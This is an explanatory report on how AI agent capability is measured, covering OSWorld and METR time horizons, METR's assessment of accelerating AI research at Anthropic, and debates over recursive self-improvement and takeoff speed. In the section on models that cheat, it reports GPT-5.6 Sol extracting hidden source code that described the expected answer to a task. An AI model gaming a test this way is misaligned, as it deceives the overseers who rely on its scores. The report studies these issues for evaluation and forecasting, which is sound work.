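| OSWorld, screenshots only | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| OSWorld | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| OSWorld-Pro | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | August 2026 | Sai, from the company Simular | 73% |

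OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of the original test. If the two are about equally hard, agents went from a fifth of the human score to slightly above it in 18 months, and their odds of success rose about 21-fold, doubling about every four months. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether the rise was steady, but steady improvement could have produced it.

OSWorld-Pro divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scores the steps along the way. Dong found that models still made mistakes with clicks and sometimes took actions unrelated to the current subgoal. OSWorld 2.0 is a separate test, so its lower scores don't mean agents got worse over the summer.

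### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score stops being informative once agents pass most of a test. METR's time horizon stays informative for longer because its tasks range from a few seconds of human work to more than 20 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

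p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that capability indexes use. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

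For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h is 12 hours and β works out to about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model will succeed at 81% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

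METR times people who, like the AI models, are new to each project. Someone who already knows the code might finish a two-hour task much sooner.

### From four minutes to a working week

The first four rows of the table come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's later data. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

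| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min (32–106) | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min |
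| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h |

The 80% time horizons are about a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% ones, and they can rank models differently. Opus 4.6's time horizon is almost twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50% success but somewhat shorter at 80%.

METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it needed harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's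 time horizon is 2.3 times that of Mythos Preview, which came out five months earlier. That is about one doubling every four months, though the two time horizons come from different sets of tasks.

### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

The set METR used until then had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The original set was even sparser. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in it between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models made their progress in 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects that the tasks were contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers.

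The timings are also noisy. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they appear. Correcting for this might cut the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

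The fitted curve can also behave oddly near the limit of the tasks. If Opus 4.6 had done better and passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few unexpected failures on easy tasks make it shallower, which pushes the 50% point further out.

METR found a mistake with a similar effect in its own calculation. Its program had penalised steep curves, and when METR corrected this in March 2026, the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12. Excluding the publicly available tasks would have lowered it further, to about 7 hours. METR's David Rein insisted that the measurement really is "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

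Some models also cheat by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated that model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR normally counts cheating as failure. This prevents models from earning credit for tricks, but it may understate their ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable.

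### Whether the trend bent

These problems matter less for the long-term trend than for any single model, because time horizons grew about 300-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. If the estimate for either model were off by a factor of two, the average doubling time would change by less than three weeks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled steadily, about every seven months, since 2019, but suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's January 2026 estimates depend strongly on where the trend line begins.

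| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so could an unlucky starting point. METR put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version at 3.6, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, at about 5. A trend line that starts at the end of this flat stretch will look steep. The stretch may not have been flat, because METR's intervals are wide enough to hide real progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

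We can avoid choosing a break point in 2024 by extending the old trend from GPT-4, which came before the flat stretch. With a doubling every 196.5 days, the time horizon should have reached about 3 hours by April 2026. METR measured 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, with a lower limit of 8.5 hours. The old trend predicts only 6 hours even if GPT-4's true time horizon was at the top of its interval, so the old rate seems too slow whatever date we choose for the change.

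The size of the speed-up is much less certain. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models had not changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones, which made the trend line steeper. After the March correction, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

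Mythos Preview was about 16 months ahead of the old trend. That lead is large enough to make a forecast wrong, but far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful check on METR's results because it combines many tests and doesn't rely on timing people. Epoch AI found that the record score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This suggests the speed-up wasn't limited to METR's software tasks, although many of the index's tests also have answers that a computer can check.

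The size of this change again depends on how one divides the record. When Epoch AI compared models with and without reasoning, it found that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6, a ratio of 2.3 rather than 1.9. The April break came five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning training was not the only cause.

The two measures agree fairly well. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon would double about every four months at 14 points a year, and about every eight months at the slower rate before April 2024. But the rule comes from models in METR's own data, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

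Public models have not clearly sped up a second time. Mythos Preview looked like the start of a new acceleration, with about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index, AECI. Todd calculated that if METR's results followed that index, Mythos should have an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours, though with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. That is one doubling less than predicted and would put Mythos roughly back on the existing trend. Todd had thought Mythos might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, since it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor.

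In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in capability with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic's unreleased models.

### A one-time gain or a lasting change

The growth of training compute did not speed up in 2024, so something must have increased the progress from each doubling of compute. *METR Time Horizons* suggests reinforcement learning, the training behind reasoning models. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so companies could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Once it takes up a large share of those budgets, it can grow only as fast as they do, and time horizons should go back to doubling every seven months. The essay predicted this for 2026 or 2027.

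This would be a case of released compute, like the catch-up after AlexNet. The gain would remain even if growth slowed again. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than they otherwise would have been, equal to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was almost four times that of Opus 4.5, which was released less than five months earlier. This is evidence against the view of one reader of the essay, who thought the slowdown had already begun because 80% time horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't show a slowdown either, although the forecast could still come true in 2027.

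Other people expect growth to get even faster. Todd reports a common argument that long tasks mainly require planning and correcting errors, so a model that learns to do these well enough for a project of several weeks should also be able to handle one of several months. Each doubling would then be easier than the last. One of Todd's readers objected that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a three-week task alone can't necessarily lead a large project for years.

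The time horizons of public models have kept doubling about every four months, which is faster than before 2024 but fairly steady. So far, this matches neither prediction, though two and a half years of noisy data can't rule out a slow change in either direction. Steady doubling is enough to explain why agents seemed to become useful so suddenly.

### Work outside the test suite

Agents are much weaker in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied its time-horizon method to fields beyond software, including self-driving cars, and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the main developers of the method put time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software, partly because models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. That gap is five to seven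 doublings. If computer use improves as fast as software, doubling every four months, it lags by about two years. The same general improvement can therefore look like a series of separate leaps, as in Moravec's flood metaphor.

The gap between tests and real work may be harder to close. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

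Naam used internal figures from AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An estimate based on capability indexes would have been 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. Some of that gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers to a field, and an expert may work up to ten times faster. At OpenAI, this could explain all but about a factor of three. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. If that continues, the faster doubling since 2024 will become a less and less reliable guide to progress in ordinary research.

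### The AI 2027 scenario

In 2025 the leaders of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which agents stumble through 2025 and then improve very quickly. Its description of 2025 was reasonably accurate. Early in the year the best agents failed about half of the one-hour software tasks they tried, and by the end of the year the longest tasks any agent could complete 80% of the time were still only a little over an hour long.

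According to Naam, the scenario's original chart showed agents completing software tasks that take people months by about November 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. The measured figure in November was about a week. If "months" means two working months, or roughly 334 hours, the forecast was about eight times the measured figure. That is three doublings, which put agents about 11 months behind the scenario. If the chart refers to 80% success, they were further behind. Naam considers the scenario wrong by a factor of more than 100 for real work, although the forecasters had warned that real tasks might be much harder than test tasks. They have since revised their forecasts.

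Zvi concludes nearly the opposite, that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He uses a different measure, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Both comparisons could be right, which would mean that AI has started to speed up research while its agents are still much less capable than the scenario assumed. Perhaps researchers can get a lot of help from an agent even if it needs frequent supervision.

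The later part of the scenario is hard to judge from the record so far because it depends on how much easier or harder each further doubling becomes. A METR author notes that changing this number in the AI Futures model can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

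## AI research at Anthropic, 2025 to 2026: a measured acceleration and its causes

Most of the evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development is inside the companies that build it. METR examined some of this evidence at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German copy of METR's summary, explains why. Each improvement tends to make the next one harder, and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably need a large increase in some other input.

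By the end, most of the team believed Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were unsure of the number and would not have been surprised if it was really closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and historical records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and staff numbers. METR also saw how much code the company produced, how much it spent on running AI agents, and the results of internal staff surveys. It interviewed about 15 employees on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

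In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

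Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

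### Twice the old rate on AECI

METR's published case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That is about two years of progress in one, which puts Anthropic a year ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity is ten years, so the acceleration is so far much too small to count as one. However, the earlier period began in March 2024, around the time the public index sped up. If both changes are real, Anthropic's recent acceleration comes on top of that earlier one.

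dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points, close to the 14 points a year on the public index since September 2024, though the two scales may differ.

The ratio depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the company has sped up by less than 1.9 times. METR's other explanation was that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are misleading and 1.9 could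 still be right for Anthropic.

The newest models also strongly influence a trend that covers only one year. The Indian Express describes three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

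Those models are also the hardest to measure, because they pass most of the tests. Such an index is based on an S-shaped curve relating ability to test scores. A gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% on one test would raise it only from 98% to 99.3% on an easier one, or about one more right answer in a hundred questions. Anthropic needs harder tests to measure gains at this level well.

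### Tasks with clear answers

AECI covers well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. METR is less sure how much Anthropic's models have improved at messier work. In an earlier experiment, METR (2025) had an AI agent write code for a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a person's review.

Agents have improved a lot since then, and the gap may have narrowed. But if Anthropic's models are improving faster at passing tests than at producing usable work, AECI overstates the acceleration. METR also considered the opposite error, since growth in AECI has sometimes understated how fast models' real-world effects grew.

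### A jump or a steeper line

A company can get a one-time jump in scores by training an unusually large model, and progress may then return to its old pace. Faster research should instead make scores rise more steeply from one model to the next. Both raise the average rate over a year, so an estimate of 1.9 doesn't by itself show which happened.

Zvi thinks a jump at Claude Mythos Preview can't be the whole explanation, because the unreleased models continue to rise faster than the old trend. The public models alone could show just a jump. dprkay agrees with Zvi, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller change in slope also fits the chart, with progress 1.63 times as fast after Mythos as before. When dprkay started the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from using Mythos, the ratio was 1.69.

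These trend lines are the work of one person, dprkay, who had Claude draw them from a small number of models with wide error bars. But they show that part of the 1.9 could come from a single large step. Dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

### What the finding about compute rules out

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Progress could still have depended on compute while something else made it speed up.

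Suppose that before October 2025 Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, which are typical estimates for the industry. Effective compute would then have grown 15-fold a year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growth of 15 × 15, or 225-fold a year. If training compute still grew only fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow 45-fold.

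| Yearly growth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 45-fold |
| Effective compute | 15-fold | 225-fold |
| Share of growth from training compute | 59% | 30% |

In this example, better methods account for all of the acceleration, but growth in training compute still provides almost a third of the progress. If training compute had stopped growing, progress would have been about 40% faster than before instead of twice as fast. Even that 40% depends on researchers being able to find the same improvements without larger training runs to test them on.

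The example also assumes that each doubling of effective compute still adds the same number of points on AECI. When companies introduced reasoning models, each doubling of training compute began to add more points on the public index. Something similar could explain part of the rise at Anthropic, so its methods may have improved less than 45-fold.

METR's published finding also covers only training compute. Anthropic uses other compute to test ideas and to run the AI agents that help its researchers, and readers can't see how quickly those uses grew. The finding therefore contradicts a strict version of the first claim, that AI speeds up only when training compute grows faster. It doesn't show how much of the speed-up depended on having more compute for research.

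### How much of it AI caused

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks that other factors played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The timing supports this, because the acceleration began around October 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 came out and months before Mythos, and researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then train its successor.

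Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders have little to check it against. Some of the interviews point to other causes. As dprkay notes, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted and METR labelled only as a non-AI factor.

The 80% refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the current rate is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would be about 1.18 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, less than the headline "twice as fast" suggests.

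For now, AI mostly assists people. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues in three steps that the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers must be much larger than twofold.

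1. Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which is only one of the two factors in effective compute. If training compute keeps its old pace, algorithmic efficiency has to speed up by more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute has not sped up, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
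3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the speed-up of labour might be about tenfold.

The first step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from better methods. If that share is s, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra's factor of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between two thirds and a half. At the 41% share in the example above, the factor is about 3.5.

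Cotra uses a tenfold speed-up in labour to mean that each researcher could think, read, talk and write ten times as fast, as if they lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This is a stricter standard than having ten times as many researchers, who would achieve less because they would have to coordinate and would often work on the same problems.

Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. The table shows the results of the first two steps for different estimates of the overall speed-up, assuming that AI caused all of it and that compute and better methods had contributed equally to earlier progress.

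| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of algorithmic efficiency | Speed-up of labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The speed-ups that would not have surprised METR, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, thus require 2.6 to 25 times as much labour. The labour required also depends on AI's share of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, algorithmic efficiency would have grown at 1.36 times its old rate without AI, and AI raised this to 2.8 times. AI then slightly more than doubled the rate, which requires about four times as much labour, at the bottom of Cotra's range.

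Weighting labour and experimental compute equally is also a simplification. If labour accounted for 70% of the rate of discovery instead of half, making discoveries 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times as much labour. If it accounted for 30%, it would take 21 times as much.

The weakest assumption may be that AI helps only by adding labour. Agents could also help researchers choose better experiments or make programs use the chips more efficiently, so that the same experimental compute tests more ideas. A smaller speed-up of labour would then be enough to explain METR's result. Cotra's broader point still holds, because a company that doubles its rate of progress without speeding up the growth of its compute has to get much more out of something else. That doesn't establish whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

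### What staff report

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds the result surprisingly close to her own tenfold estimate.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR had also found, in a 2025 experiment, that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI helps now, but it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

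METR (2026) later surveyed people about the value of their work with AI tools. Respondents' median estimate was that the tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, but they said they worked 3 times as fast. Speed overstates value if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that the tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

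Anthropic has run into these problems before. It used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, which assessed the dangers its models might pose. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The company had also cited a fourfold productivity gain in connection with Mythos. On one reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean that AI assistance was as useful to Anthropic as having technical staff who worked without AI but could fit four hours of work into every hour, without tiring. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

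Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa, 2026). In a simple model where code counts for a third of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

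Running Cotra's first two steps backwards shows that the exact productivity figure has little effect on the estimate of overall progress. With the same equal weights, a true twelvefold speed-up of labour would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. If the employees had overestimated their gain threefold and the true speed-up was fourfold, progress would still be 1.5 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with a much smaller acceleration.

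### Anthropic's position

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests of research ability were becoming too easy for its models.

That statement could be true even if METR's estimate is right. Anthropic compared its research with and without AI at the same moment, while METR compared progress in 2026 with progress in earlier years. By METR's central figures, progress with AI is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without it.

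METR also assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, also contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets it if progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra believes it already has. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close enough to two that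 either view is defensible, but the 1.4 obtained with other companies' models would put Anthropic well below the threshold.

McCandlish responded on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say by how much. He promised to publish a report in the following weeks with the company's own analysis of how fast its research was moving and where it stood in relation to the policy.

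### OpenAI's research agents

METR's assessment covers only one company, and there is no equivalent for OpenAI, which aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI have grown slowly, which doesn't suggest that research there has doubled in speed, but they measure only what agents can do reliably.

OpenAI's researchers are certainly using AI more. From a chart OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that by 15 August a researcher at the 90th percentile of usage was using $7,500 of AI a day at list prices, twice as much as on 10 July. That comes to about $1.9 million over 250 working days, or about $190,000 if OpenAI's true costs are a tenth of the list price, as dprkay supposes.

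The heaviest users at OpenAI may be near the balance in Moravec's 1998 model, where a researcher and a computer cost the same. But their computing costs doubled in five weeks, and Dprkay expects only a few more doublings to be affordable. AI assistance can speed up research without faster growth in training compute, but companies still have to pay for the compute that runs the assistants.

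## Forecasts of a takeoff: a sudden leap, a fast climb, or diminishing returns

AI can speed up research, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, without causing a takeoff. A takeoff would require the extra progress to produce still more progress, fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. People have disagreed since the 1960s about whether that would happen.

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people could, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

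His argument shows that machines could keep improving without people, but not how fast. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires each gain in ability to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next improvement, and most later debate has been about whether it would.

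### Chimpanzees and the world economy

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI takeoff would be abrupt, and one of his main examples is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a similar basic design, yet only humans build spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change to a mind can have enormous practical effects. Evolution took millions of years to make that change, but engineers, or an AI working on its own design, might make a similar one quickly. AI could then go from less capable than people to far more capable with little warning.

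Paul Christiano disagreed in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He pointed out that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building technology, so their failure at both is little evidence of how useful a slightly weaker mind could be. AI developers do select for usefulness. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will probably have built one that is slightly worse, and it will already have changed the world a good deal.

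The comparison also mixes two changes, better brains and accumulated knowledge. People had modern brains for more than 100,000 years before they built a spacecraft, and they needed most of that time to accumulate knowledge. This weakens the case that a better brain alone produces a leap. But it is less reassuring about AI, because a language model learns much of that accumulated knowledge in a single training run.

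Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while the world economy grows roughly 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. In effect, the test is whether the world would have a few years of extraordinary but survivable change before the most extreme change began.

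But output can lag far behind what AI can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. If AI improved steadily in laboratories for several years and only then transformed the economy, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, even though anyone watching the laboratories could have seen it coming.

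### When feedback speeds up

A small model shows what it takes for AI research to speed itself up. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI company gets from fixed hardware, and let R be all the research effort spent on it so far:

S = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research effort, the number of times S doubles when R doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps.

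1. To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. S is twice as high as it was at the same point in the previous doubling, so effort arrives twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, which is ordinary exponential growth. The table assumes the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

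| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% longer | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that researchers commonly estimate for recent years, this would take more than six years. With r at 0.8, feedback is too weak to sustain itself and progress slows from the first month, but the ten doublings still take only about two years. Progress can therefore be very fast despite diminishing returns, and the speed of the first doubling matters as much as r.

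Whether a first doubling could take only a month depends on how much extra research effort automation would provide. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect companies to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The earlier calculation that a training cluster could run between 11,600 and 116,000 copies of the model it trained makes this plausible, if one copy can do a researcher's whole job.

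### Estimating r

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. In their model, AI that could fully automate its own development might then produce dramatically better AI within months, even on fixed hardware.

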